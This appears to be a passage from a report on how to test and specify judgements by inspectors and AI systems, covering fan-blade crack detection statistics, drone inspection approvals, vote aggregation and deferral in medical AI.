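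Ultrasound detects a crack by the sound it reflects rather than the heat it produces, so it avoids the false marks caused by sunlight and warm bodies. Its results also don't depend on how somebody read the thermal image. Pratt & Whitney's ultrasonic method can find smaller cracks too, but it is unsuitable for complex shapes and doesn't cover the entire blade, so thermal scans are still necessary.

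Inspectors also have to interpret ultrasonic marks. By the end of January 2023, they had found such marks in 102 blades. The NTSB reports that Pratt & Whitney cut open 15 of these blades and confirmed cracks in nine. The company had favoured blades whose marks looked most like cracks, so nine out of 15 is probably higher than the rate for the whole group. The true share could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the other 87 blades was cracked, to 94 per cent, if all of them were. Cutting a blade open can confirm a crack, much as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but it destroys the blade.

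## Aircraft inspection: testing inspectors and machines on known defects

Pratt & Whitney estimated that a thermal scan would find a shallow crack in one corner of a fan blade only about 35 per cent of the time. This figure is a probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers measure such probabilities on parts with known flaws, so experts don't have to vote on which marks are cracks.

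### From known cracks to a detection curve

The main American guide is the Department of Defense's advisory handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which the department revalidated in 2018. According to the handbook, a test should establish the largest crack an inspection can miss, which matters more for safety than the smallest crack it can find.

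1. Engineers make or collect parts with cracks of known size, along with sound parts. If inspectors report only "crack" or "no crack", the test needs at least 60 places with a crack and three times as many without.
2. Inspectors examine the parts without knowing which are cracked. The organisers pick them at random from the people who do the job, and they follow their normal procedure.
3. Statisticians fit a curve that shows how the chance of detection rises with the size of the crack.
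4. They find the size at which the curve reaches 90 per cent, then increase it to allow for luck in the results. This larger size, called a90/95, is the one for which the method gets credit.

One common curve uses the odds of detection, which are the chance of finding a crack divided by the chance of missing it. Suppose the results fit this formula, with size in millimetres:

ln(odds) = 4 × size − 4

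The odds of finding a 1-millimetre crack are 1, so inspectors find it half the time. The odds reach 9, which means 90 per cent detection, at about 1.55 millimetres. That is a best estimate, and about half of all such experiments would give a figure that is too low. The statisticians might therefore report 1.8 millimetres as the size detected 90 per cent of the time, using a calculation that gives a large enough figure in 95 per cent of experiments. Testing more cracks would narrow this margin, so a company with a good method has a reason to pay for a larger test.

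The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report* describes 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence as the usual requirement in aerospace.

### Twenty-nine finds out of 29

If only one size of crack matters, the test doesn't need a curve. Inspectors can examine 29 cracks of that size, and the method passes if they find all of them. If the true chance of detection were only 90 per cent, they would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. That is below 5 per cent, so finding all 29 gives 95 per cent confidence that the true chance is at least 90 per cent. Finding 28 out of 28 would not quite be enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2 per cent.

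This is a hard test for a good method:

| True chance of finding each crack | Chance of finding all 29 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 75% |

A test that allows one miss needs 46 cracks. A company can't repeat the 29-crack test until it passes, because a method with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would have a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

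Even a method that passes may miss one crack in ten. Airlines inspect the same part many times, but the handbook lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" as a common misconception. Three inspections would together miss only one crack in a thousand if they were independent. They may not be, because a crack that looks like grit to one inspector may look like grit to the next, as happened with the blade from United 328.

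### What happens to disagreement

If one inspector reports a crack and another passes the same spot, the record of how the part was made shows who was right. Agreement among inspectors doesn't count, so if five pass a cracked part and a sixth finds the crack, only the sixth is correct. Software also gets credit for finding a crack too faint for any inspector to see.

Differences between inspectors still affect the result, so the Department of Defense considers it unacceptable to test only the best one. Averaging can also hide large differences. In one of the handbook's examples, an analyst wrongly pools results from four engine disks and gets an a90/95 of 0.132 inches (3.4 millimetres) from a curve that doesn't describe any of the four. The same can happen when results from different inspectors are pooled. If half of them find 99 per cent of 2-millimetre cracks and the other half find 81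 per cent, the average is 90 per cent, but the detection rate for any one aircraft is 99 or 81 per cent, depending on who inspects it. NASA addresses this by choosing standard flaw sizes conservatively, so that most trained and certified inspectors should reach 90 per cent detection.

### Where known defects fall short

Artificial flaws can be easier or harder to find than real ones. The handbook accepts notches cut by electric sparks for checking that a scan covers the whole part, but not for measuring how well the scan finds fatigue cracks. For example, thermal imaging that detects the heat from crack faces rubbing together would probably miss an open notch, because its faces don't touch.

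Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2021), in *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance of Aircraft Engine Blades*, note that dropping a weight on a part makes a realistic dent, but artificial tears and burns look quite different from real ones, so they used scrapped engine blades instead. Inspectors had already circled the damage in red pen, and the researchers removed the ink with methylated spirit and cotton buds, taking care to leave the dirt.

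People may also try harder when they are being tested. In a test, a quarter of the places they examine might be cracked, whereas thermal imaging found only about one cracked fan blade every two years. Testing inspectors where they normally work helps a little. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities*, from AANC, an aviation research centre at Sandia National Laboratories, describes an experiment to measure detection curves where airlines inspect their aircraft. But inspectors who know about the test still expect to find something.

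False calls need a separate limit, because an inspector who rejects every part will find 29 cracks out of 29. The handbook specifies at least 100 sound places to show a false-call rate below 1 per cent. That is a bare minimum, because a method with a true rate of 3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of making no false calls at 100 sound places.

Even a low rate of false rejections matters when cracks are rare. Suppose 10 blades in 10,000 are cracked. A method that finds 90 per cent of cracks and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound blades will reject 9 cracked blades and about 100 sound ones.

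The method works best for cracks because a crack is either there or not, and engineers can measure it. The handbook requires a clear, measurable definition of size, and warns that this is difficult for shapeless damage such as corrosion. With dents and wear, inspectors also have to decide how much damage is acceptable. A detection curve can show how often inspectors find a nick half a millimetre deep, but it can't show whether a blade with that nick should fly.

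### Fifty people and 26 engine blades

Aust and Pons, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, studied this kind of judgement at an engine maintenance company that funded their research. In their *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022), 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly workers looked at photographs of 26 blades and decided whether each blade was fit for service. They saw every photograph twice, in random order.

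On average, they gave the same answer both times for 82.5 per cent of the blades, and matched the reference standard both times for 67.7 per cent. When someone changed their answer, one of the two was right, so a single answer was right about 76 per cent of the time. All 50 people agreed on only four blades, or 15.4 per cent. That figure is low partly because unanimity gets harder with every person added. Two people agreed on 65.4 per cent of the blades and five on 30.8 per cent.

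Some people were highly consistent but had very different thresholds. One gave the same answer twice for every blade and rejected 12 of the 18 sound ones. Another changed their mind about only one blade, never rejected a sound one, and passed seven of the eight defective blades both times.

Aust and Pons report that 20 of the 50 met the required standard for false alarms and misses. But judging from the individual figures, this standard seems to have counted a mistake only if the person made it both times. The 20 appear to include someone who changed their answer on 13 of the 26 blades and was right both times on only 11. A test of inspectors should count every wrong answer, since an inspector normally sees a blade once.

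The reference standard in this kind of study can be an opinion. In their study with scrapped blades, Aust, Pons and Mitrovic tested 50 people on 137 images. They had the dangerous defects identified by one expert in bench inspection and one in borescope inspection (which uses a camera on a thin tube inserted into an assembled engine). Neither expert took the test, but only one expert judged each type of image, so a second opinion might have changed some answers.

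That study also shows how much a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of defects. People found every nick, but only 19 per cent of dents on the flat of the blade and 11 per cent of cracks. Few images showed cracks, however. People found 72 per cent of defects in the mildest of three severity grades and 99 per cent in the worst.

### Software and a 3D scanner

Aust and Pons's *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* (2022) compared people with three machines, each of which inspected the same images or blades as the people.

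| Test | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of single blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing software) |
| 20 borescope images | 63.8% | 47.4% (AI) |
| 26 blades, held in the hand | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

Both programs gave identical answers when they inspected the images again, although about half of those answers were wrong. The image-processing software looked for damage to a blade's edges, so it often missed dents elsewhere. The AI was a commercial prototype that often mistook harmless deposits for damage. It was also at a disadvantage because it was given single images, when in normal use it would process a series of video frames of each blade.

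The scanner compared each blade's shape with the intended shape and marked any difference in red. It took about 55 seconds per blade, not counting setup, while people took 22. Its perfect score is encouraging, but 26 blades are too few to meet the 29-of-29 standard, even if all of them had been damaged.

The researchers also didn't test how the scanner handles built-up dirt, which changes a blade's shape without damaging it. The operator could allow for small differences, but if the allowance were too large, the scanner would miss real damage. The scanner measures how far a blade departs from its design, but a person still has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

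The human figure for the hand-held blades comes from *Comparison of Visual and Visual–Tactile Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021), which tested only six people. They found 42 per cent of dents on the flat of the blade when viewing it on a screen, 83 per cent when looking at the actual blade and 100 per cent when they could also feel it. But handling the blades did not make them better at recognising sound ones, which they wrongly rejected 43 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent on a screen.

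### AI that reads borescope video

More recent AI systems do better than the 2022 prototype, but their tests are still small. In *A data-driven approach for automatic aircraft engine borescope inspection defect detection*, Schaller, Li and Jenkins (2025) developed deep learning models to find blade defects because manual inspection depends heavily on the inspector's judgement and experience.

In *Robust AI-Assisted HPC Borescope Inspection*, Tse (2026) tested an AI that looks for dents and nicks in an engine's compressor. It combines many video frames into one decision about each stage, or ring of blades, because that is how inspectors work. It can flag a stage, send it for human review or pass it automatically.

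The AI had a sensitivity of 86.7 per cent and a specificity of 77.8 per cent on 48 stages from six engines it had not seen in training. It passed 37.5 per cent of the stages automatically, which Tse counts as a reduction in inspectors' workload. These percentages correspond to 30 damaged stages and 18 sound ones, of which the AI passed 18 in total. Four of the stages it passed would have been damaged, and no inspector would have looked at them again.

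The test was also too small to measure sensitivity precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 70.3 to 94.7 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be well below the usual aerospace requirement.

Tse found that an AI could score well without using the images of the blades. Borescope videos include on-screen text and icons, such as the stage number and the time. A model trained only on those parts of the picture had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of up to 93 per cent. When Tse blacked out the text and icons, balanced accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Checking the model's answers against the correct label for every stage would not have exposed this shortcut, because the answers were often right.

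Models trained on images of the blades from one camera angle and tested on images from another failed for four of the seven engines. This supports the handbook's advice to test a system under the conditions in which inspectors will use it, since a good detection rate from one angle may not hold from another.

### How drones gained approval

Airlines have made more progress with drones that photograph the outside of an aircraft. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* describes two routes to approval. An airline can add drones to its maintenance manual and show its national authority that a drone inspection is equivalent to the usual one. This approval can cover the airline's whole fleet, but other airlines can't rely on it. Or a manufacturer can test the drone and add it to the manual for a particular aircraft model and task. Every airline with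 that model can then use the drone for that task.

Airbus took the second route for lightning checks on the A320 family, using drones from the French company Donecle, as Aviation Week's *Drones Finally Approved For Lightning Checks, Dent Measurement Next* reported. Lightning can leave small burns or holes in an aircraft's skin. Boeing later added drones from Donecle and its Dutch competitor Mainblades to the 737 manual.

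Delta Air Lines took the first route, comparing drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and types of aircraft, and invited the FAA to watch. It submitted its data in autumn 2023, and Aviation Week's *Delta Obtains FAA Acceptance For Drone Inspections On Mainline Fleet* reports that the FAA accepted the plan in February 2024. Delta's *Industry first* says the airline would begin with inspections after lightning strikes. Drones take the pictures, and trained technicians and inspectors study them to decide whether the aircraft is airworthy.

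Requiring a drone inspection to be equivalent to a mechanic's is sensible when the drone only replaces a ladder, but equivalence doesn't establish the probability of detection. If mechanics find 70 per cent of lightning marks, a drone inspection that also finds 70 per cent is equivalent. Comparing the two methods on ordinary aircraft won't reveal marks that both miss, so a stronger test would include aircraft with damage in places the organisers already know.

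Switzerland's approval covers a wider range of work. Jet Aviation (2024), a business aviation company, announced in May 2024 that the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation had approved its use of drones and AI for general visual inspections, which are regulated checks for surface defects. The approval is for inspection "by images". Jet Aviation launched the service in the United States for non-regulated work, such as inspections before a sale, according to The Air Charter Journal's *Jet Aviation Launches Automated Drone and AI Technology for Aircraft Inspections*.

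### Who may decide that an aircraft is safe

Approving a drone to take photographs is different from approving an AI to judge them. In 2025 Aviation Week asked the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) what a company would have to prove to get AI certified for drone inspections. Both referred the magazine to their AI road maps, which set out plans but don't specify a test.

EASA's road map begins with AI that assists a person, which is the current stage. EASA doesn't expect systems whose decisions a person cannot override until at least 2035 to 2050. Singapore's aviation authority said a company would have to work with a manufacturer and an airline to show that the AI's results were similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's.

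For now, people make the decisions. Delta's maintenance team reviews every photograph. Some Mainblades customers use AI to speed up their work, but they still have to look at each picture. GE Aerospace uses an AI-enabled camera inside engines to count and index the blades as they turn, while technicians decide whether each blade is fit for service.

Donecle's chief executive, Matthieu Claybrough, says that technicians are good at spotting unexpected damage and AI is good at finding small marks. He wants to combine the two at first, then let AI remove the easy pictures, so that a technician might see only 500 out of 1,000 photographs of a large aircraft. He expects AI to be fully qualified to complete inspection tasks around 2028.

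Using an AI to remove pictures requires much stronger evidence than using it to highlight marks on them, because no one will look at the removed pictures and catch damage the AI missed. A 29-of-29 result would show only that the AI keeps at least 90 per cent of the pictures with damage. To show with the same confidence that it keeps at least 99 per cent, a company would need to test it on 299 damaged areas without a miss.

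## How the cases compare and what they imply for specifying AI behaviour

The table compares ten kinds of judgement from the cases above.

| Case | What fixes the label | When the truth comes out | Costlier error | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A panel of radiologists | Within days if there is a CT scan, otherwise often never | Usually a miss | For software that marks nodules, evidence that doctors do better with it |
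| Skin photographs | Dermatologists' ranked lists | After a biopsy, if there is one | Missing a melanoma | None (research only) |
| Mammograms | Biopsy, or about two years without a cancer | Weeks for recalled women, years for the rest | A miss, though false alarms are far more common | In MASAI, interval cancers no more than 20% above the old rate |
| Breast biopsies | Three pathologists at one microscope | Often never, because treatment changes the outcome | Untreated cancer or needless surgery, depending on the case | None (research only) |
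| Liver biopsies in drug trials | Two pathologists, with a third to break ties | Years later, if at all | Neither, since both blur a drug's effect | Kappa with the panel no more than 0.1 below that of unaided pathologists |
| Street photographs | Annotators' votes | Seconds later, in the next frames | Missing a person | None (public test sets only) |
| Cars cutting in on a motorway | Distances and times in a UN regulation | Within a few seconds | Braking too late | No collision that a competent and careful driver would have avoided |
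| Fan blades in service | An inspector or a team | When someone cuts the blade open or it breaks | Passing a crack | Thermal scans at least every 1,000 flights, plus ultrasound |
| Engine parts with known flaws | Measurement of the flaw | Before the test | Passing a crack | 90% detection with 95% confidence |
| Aircraft skin photographed by drones | A technician | When someone examines the spot up close | Missing damage | Equivalence to the usual inspection |

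The cases differ most in how quickly and cheaply somebody can get more evidence. A doctor who is unsure about a mammogram can order an ultrasound or a biopsy, and a few days' delay rarely matters. A car may have about a second, which is too little time for a panel to review the scene, but it can slow down, which gives its sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. An airline can have a blade scanned again cheaply. Cutting the blade open gives a firmer answer but destroys it.

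Acting on a judgement can also make it harder to tell whether the judgement was right. Once a surgeon removes a borderline breast lesion, no one can see how it would have developed. An inspector's note does not change a crack, which keeps growing if the blade goes back into service.

Most of the acceptance criteria compare the new method with people. The test on known flaws can use a fixed detection rate because engineers know the right answers beforehand.

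### How likely must a crack be before someone should act?

Suppose ten qualified inspectors independently examine a scan of a fan blade that shows a faint mark, and four of them see a crack. Suppose also that passing a cracked blade costs 50 times as much as rejecting a sound one.

If the chance of a crack is *p*, passing the blade has an expected cost of 50 × *p*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). Rejecting is cheaper when:

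50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ 51, which is about 2 per cent

Doctors use the same reasoning. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more. This means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Somebody has to choose the ratio of 50, because nothing in the image determines it. A ratio of 10 would put the threshold at 9 per cent, and a ratio of 1,000 would put it at 0.1 per cent. Two inspectors who agree completely about the mark could still disagree about what to do with the blade because they use different ratios.

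### Why 40 per cent of the votes is not a 40 per cent chance

Suppose each inspector recognises 60 per cent of real cracks but also calls 20 per cent of harmless marks cracks. A vote for "crack" is then three times as likely if the crack is real (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and a vote for "harmless" is half as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.8). Together, four votes for "crack" and six for "harmless" multiply the odds of a crack by:

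3⁴ × (½)⁶ = 81 ÷ 64, or about 1.27

The odds are therefore almost the same as before anyone voted. The chance of a crack depends mainly on how many marks of this kind are cracks:

| Share of such marks that are cracks | Chance of a crack after the vote | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.3% | Pass |
| 1 in 40 | 3.1% | Reject |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | Reject |
| 1 in 2 | 56% | Reject |

People often forget this starting rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 15 per cent of people and a test that is 80 per cent accurate. Someone who tests positive has a 41 per cent chance of having the disease, but a doctor who ignored the starting rate would estimate 80 per cent.

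The rest of this section assumes that 1 mark in 40 is a crack. At that rate, four votes justify rejecting the blade, but three do not, because the chance of a crack with three votes is only 0.5 per cent. The next table compares voting rules on 1,000 marks, of which 25 are cracks. The total penalty is the sum of 50 for each missed crack and 1 for each sound blade rejected.

| Reject the blade if a crack is seen by | Cracks missed | Sound blades rejected | Total cost |
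|---|---|---|---|
| A single inspector, working alone | 10 | 195 | 695 |
| At least six of ten | 9.2 | 6 | 465 |
| At least four of ten | 1.4 | 118 | 186 |
| Any of the ten | Almost none | 870 | 870 |

A majority vote produces few false alarms, but in blade inspection a false alarm is less serious than a missed defect. The rule that does the least harm overall therefore flags some blades that most inspectors would pass.

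These figures assume that the inspectors make their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same teacher, ten votes may contain little more information than one. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that any number of experts who duplicate one another are no more accurate than one. Language models can share errors too. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), their unanimous votes were wrong 13.4 per cent of the time on a set of medical exam questions and 79.0 per cent of the time on expert-level questions.

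A vote share can also understate the probability that the majority is right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that if most judges are right and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer becomes nearly certain as more judges vote, even if its share stays at 60 per cent. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that vote shares in 39 datasets labelled by people understated how often the majority was right, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A standard statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability was overconfident, with a gap of about 14 points. So there is no general rule for turning votes into probabilities.

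### How outcome data supply the missing link

To make the conversion, an airline would record the inspectors' votes and then check the blades by another method. It would have to check some of the marks that most inspectors dismissed, as well as those they rejected. The share of marks with four votes out of ten that turned out to be cracks would then estimate the chance that the next such mark is a crack.

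Norway's breast screening programme has data of this kind, because two radiologists score every mammogram independently and a cancer registry records what happens later. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women for two years in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022). A mammogram went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist scored it 2 ("probably benign") or higher. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

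| Radiologists who gave a score of 2 or higher | Women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 437,096 | 0.17% (interval cancers) |
| One | 35,818 | 1.9% (found at screening) |
| Both | 14,204 | 16% (found at screening) |

When only one of the two radiologists was suspicious, half the votes corresponded to a cancer rate of about 2 per cent, which happens to be close to the threshold in the crack example. The true rate was somewhat higher, because the consensus meetings sent three-quarters of these women home without further tests. At least 97 of the women sent home had an interval cancer, and counting them brings the rate to 2.2 per cent.

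Estimating the rate of a rare hazard takes a lot of data. If an airline checked 200 marks that each had four votes and found 6 cracks, it would estimate a crack rate of 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. Showing that a true rate of 3 per cent was above the threshold would take roughly 1,000 such marks. Thermal imaging has found so few confirmed cracks in the Pratt & Whitney blades that the data linking votes to cracks would have to come largely from test parts.

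### Six possible requirements

A specification could ask for six different kinds of behaviour. Each one leads to a different response to the mark on the blade.

| Requirement | Response to the mark |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the panel's label | "Harmless" |
| Do as well as a qualified reader | "Crack" or "harmless" |
| Predict the later outcome | "3 per cent chance of a crack" |
| Report the spread of opinion | "Four in ten inspectors would call this a crack" |
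| Hand over or ask for more evidence | "Inspect with ultrasound" |
| Act as if the hazard is present whenever a competent observer might see one | Ground the blade |

Reproducing the panel's label makes most sense when the category only describes how an image looks, as with breast density. Developers can start testing without waiting for outcomes. But the majority label does not account for the cost of a miss, so in the blade example the AI must call the mark harmless even though rejecting the blade is cheaper. The label also depends on who votes. A random panel of three of the ten inspectors would call the mark a crack one time in three. Requiring unanimity before reporting a hazard would make misses more common. In the chest X-ray test set that Elangovan and colleagues used, all five radiologists reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) on only 32 of the 500 images.

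Comparing an AI with qualified readers doesn't require a perfect reference standard, and such a comparison helped AIM-NASH gain approval for scoring liver biopsies. It works best when the readers are good and the AI makes different mistakes from theirs. For the mark on the blade, however, either answer would match some qualified inspectors. Across 1,000 marks, an AI that merely equalled a single inspector would pass 10 of the 25 cracked blades. It could also share the inspectors' errors. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, AI models and dermatologists misjudged the same skin images. Faulty labels probably don't explain this, because tissue analysis had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels whose source could be traced.

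Requiring an AI to predict the outcome gives the decision-maker a probability to compare with the threshold for acting. If the predicted probability is 3 per cent, the blade should not return to service without another check. This requirement suits breast screening, where registries eventually record most cancers. It fails for borderline breast biopsies, where treatment changes the outcome, and it is slow to test for cracks that take years to break a blade. An AI may also predict well without detecting the flaw. If old blades crack more often, the AI could score well by estimating a blade's age, but it could not show an engineer where to look for the crack.

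The spread of opinion is most useful when no later event will settle the question. A woman whose biopsy borders on atypia might want to know that another pathologist could well give a different diagnosis. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept, so developers should train AI on the full spread of labels.

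Adjusting an AI's confidence to fit majority labels hides the ambiguity of cases on which experts disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with artificial data, including a group of cases on which annotators split 70 to 30. A standard adjustment cut the average error in the AI's confidence from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.3 to 9.6 points when measured against the annotators' actual opinions. Adjusting to one randomly chosen annotator's answer per case worked about as well as using the whole distribution of answers, so the remedy doesn't always require several answers per case.

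But Tao and colleagues define the true label as the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. An AI that met their standard perfectly would report 40 per cent for the mark on the blade. Anyone who took that as the chance of a crack would have an estimate about 13 times too high.

Asking for more evidence works best when the new evidence is cheap and isn't wrong in the same cases as the existing evidence. Suppose ultrasound finds 80 per cent of cracks, whatever the thermal image looks like, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound blades. An ultrasonic inspection costs a twentieth as much as rejecting a sound blade, and an extra opinion is free.

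| Response to the mark | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass the blade | 1.57 |
| Reject the blade | 0.97 |
| Ask an eleventh inspector and follow the answer | 0.82 |
| Use ultrasound and follow the result | 0.41 |

If the ultrasound is clear, the chance of a crack falls to 0.7 per cent and the blade can fly. Another opinion on the same image helps much less. The requirement fails when there is no time to refer the case, or when the AI is confidently wrong and doesn't refer it. An AI could also meet the requirement by referring every case, so the specification needs a limit on referrals.

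Acting as if the hazard is present is best when the precaution is mild and easy to reverse, as gentle braking would have been in Tempe. The same rule would be unworkable for fan blades if "a competent observer might see one" meant that any one of ten inspectors saw one, because it would ground 870 sound blades for every 1,000 marks, and nearly all of them with 100 inspectors. The specification therefore has to state how many observers, or what probability, counts as "might".

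With only two observers, it can be reasonable to act when either one sees a problem. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compared recalling only the women the first radiologist chose with recalling those either radiologist chose. Among 99,013 mammograms, including the second radiologist's choices led to 612 more recalls and detected 82 more cancers. That is about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer, which is worthwhile if missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

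### AI that knows when to ask

Developers can teach an AI which cases experts find doubtful. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) summarises a 2019 finding by Raghu and colleagues that predicting doctors' disagreement directly works better than inferring it from an AI's confidence in its diagnosis.

Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, trained one group of neural networks on the correct answers and then retrained copies of them on experts' votes. Disagreement within the first group shows what the AI hasn't learned, and the second group estimates how ambiguous the case is. The researchers added these two measures of uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain cases and measured performance on the rest.

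For images showing whether blood samples had clumped, training on experts' votes brought the AI's ranking of doubtful cases 49 per cent closer to a perfect ranking than the same method did without votes. The gain was only 7 per cent for outlining lung nodules in the LIDC-IDRI scans. The AI made no errors on the remaining blood images after setting aside somewhat less than 40 per cent of them. Six experts had labelled each blood image, but when the researchers used the votes directly, the votes of the three most accurate experts worked slightly better than the votes of all six. For a developer with a limited budget, choosing good experts may matter more than hiring many.

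An AI can also find cases that divide experts without learning from their votes. In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage*, Xu, Azam and colleagues (2026) had 15 models estimate the share of lung cancer cells that carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose an immunotherapy. On 114 slides that the models had not seen in training, the spread of their estimates correlated with the size of the error (0.77) and with disagreement among three pathologists (0.71). The system refers the 15 per cent of slides with the widest spread. It also flags scores near the treatment cutoffs of 1 and 50 per cent if the models' estimates fall on both sides of a cutoff.

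When the referred slides were excluded, the average error fell for both the pathologists and the AI. The slides the AI refers are therefore hard for people too, and one pathologist may not be able to settle the diagnosis. A panel might do better, but if the tissue is ambiguous, the laboratory may need another stain or sample.

Deferral can also exploit differences between people and AI. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a router that either accepts an AI's reading of a chest X-ray, sends the X-ray to radiologists, or sends it to them with the AI's reading. The router reached 97.5 per cent accuracy and sent 38.2 per cent of cases to radiologists. Radiologists who always saw the AI's reading reached 92.3 per cent. A simpler router that could only choose between the AI and unaided radiologists did no better than the AI alone.

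This is a large gain, but the dataset had only 324 images, and the researchers merged the radiologists' answers into one. A router given only the finding in question, not the image, also reached 97.5 per cent, so the gain apparently came from learning which findings to give to whom rather than which X-rays were ambiguous.

### The cost in referrals

The best evidence on workload comes from breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms, which evaluated the method on half of them. The AI decided alone only if it was certain, and two radiologists read the remaining 61.9 per cent. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6, compared with 6.7.

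In the evaluation half, the AI confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found. The two radiologists had disagreed about that mammogram, with one scoring it as normal and the other as suspicious. The AI can therefore be certain about a case on which experts disagree. A specification could address this by requiring referral whenever the AI is uncertain or predicts that experts would disagree, though this would increase the number of referrals.

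Recalls can also rise when radiologists read fewer mammograms. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study, published in March 2026, in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms. Cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls rose by nearly as much.

Accuracy on the cases an AI keeps is a poor measure of success, because it usually rises when the AI defers the hard ones. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, deferring 20 per cent of skin images raised accuracy on the rest from 89.7 to 95.1 per cent, though the AI still made some confident errors. The results in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* are less useful in practice, because the AI had to defer 75 per cent of images of the digestive tract to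 raise accuracy from 68.3 to 85.2 per cent. It still found only 61 per cent of the abnormalities in the images it kept.

Some systems do not reliably identify the cases where they should defer or ask for more information. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, the uncertainty scores for right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely, so deferring the least certain images would not have caught the errors. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested language models on altered medical questions. Annotators thought a doctor would decline to answer or ask for more information in 38 cases, but the models abstained in only 5 of them.

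Another approach gives the AI more authority in doubtful cases. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested several ways of combining an AI's verdicts with those of four junior radiologists. When the more serious of the two verdicts generally prevailed, sensitivity rose from 54.8 to 83.9 per cent. However, the researchers had excluded mammograms that expert radiologists first classed as "probably benign", which removed many of the doubtful cases where such a rule would matter most.

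### Should a specification separate seeing, certainty and action?

The six requirements mix what the system detects, how sure it is, and what it does. A specification could address each separately. For the blade, it might require the AI to mark every spot of unusual heat above a certain size, estimate the chance of a crack, and send the blade for ultrasound if that chance exceeds a limit.

The main advantage of separating seeing, certainty and action is that people can change one without redoing the others. If the price of a new blade doubles, the airline can raise the threshold for rejecting a blade without asking inspectors to relabel thousands of scans. It also makes it easier to tell whether two readers disagree about the image or only about the threshold. Testers can check seeing against components with known cracks, certainty against later outcomes, and action against agreed costs.

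Having a separate rule for action also makes the value judgement explicit. An AI trained on inspectors' decisions absorbs their views about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and those views may differ from the regulator's. A separate rule states that ratio, so the regulator can read it and object to it.

A developer can't define categories such as "actionable nodule" without knowing what somebody will do about the finding, so the people who write the first part must know the purpose of the third. But they can still require the AI to record the size and position of a nodule, whatever the current rule for follow-up.

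A more serious problem is that the middle part needs precise probabilities. With a threshold of 2 per cent, an AI that estimates 1 per cent when the truth is 3 per cent will pass blades that it should stop, and its average error could still be small. In Singer and colleagues' study, even the best correction left an average gap of about 4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is twice the threshold. Testers should check the probabilities near the threshold, where there may be few confirmed cracks. If they can't, a fixed rule such as "send every mark in a high-stress area for ultrasound" is safer than a calculation based on an unreliable probability.

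People may not use the stated certainty as intended either, and experts' own expressions of doubt are a weak guide to whether they are right. Sharma and colleagues checked whether radiologists were confident when their reading of an X-ray agreed with the original report and hedged when it didn't. This was true of 54.3 per cent of readings. In another 23.0 per cent, the radiologists confidently disagreed with the report, though some of them may have been right, since the report was only one radiologist's opinion. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an AI trained to imitate radiologists' hedging will learn how likely it is to be wrong.

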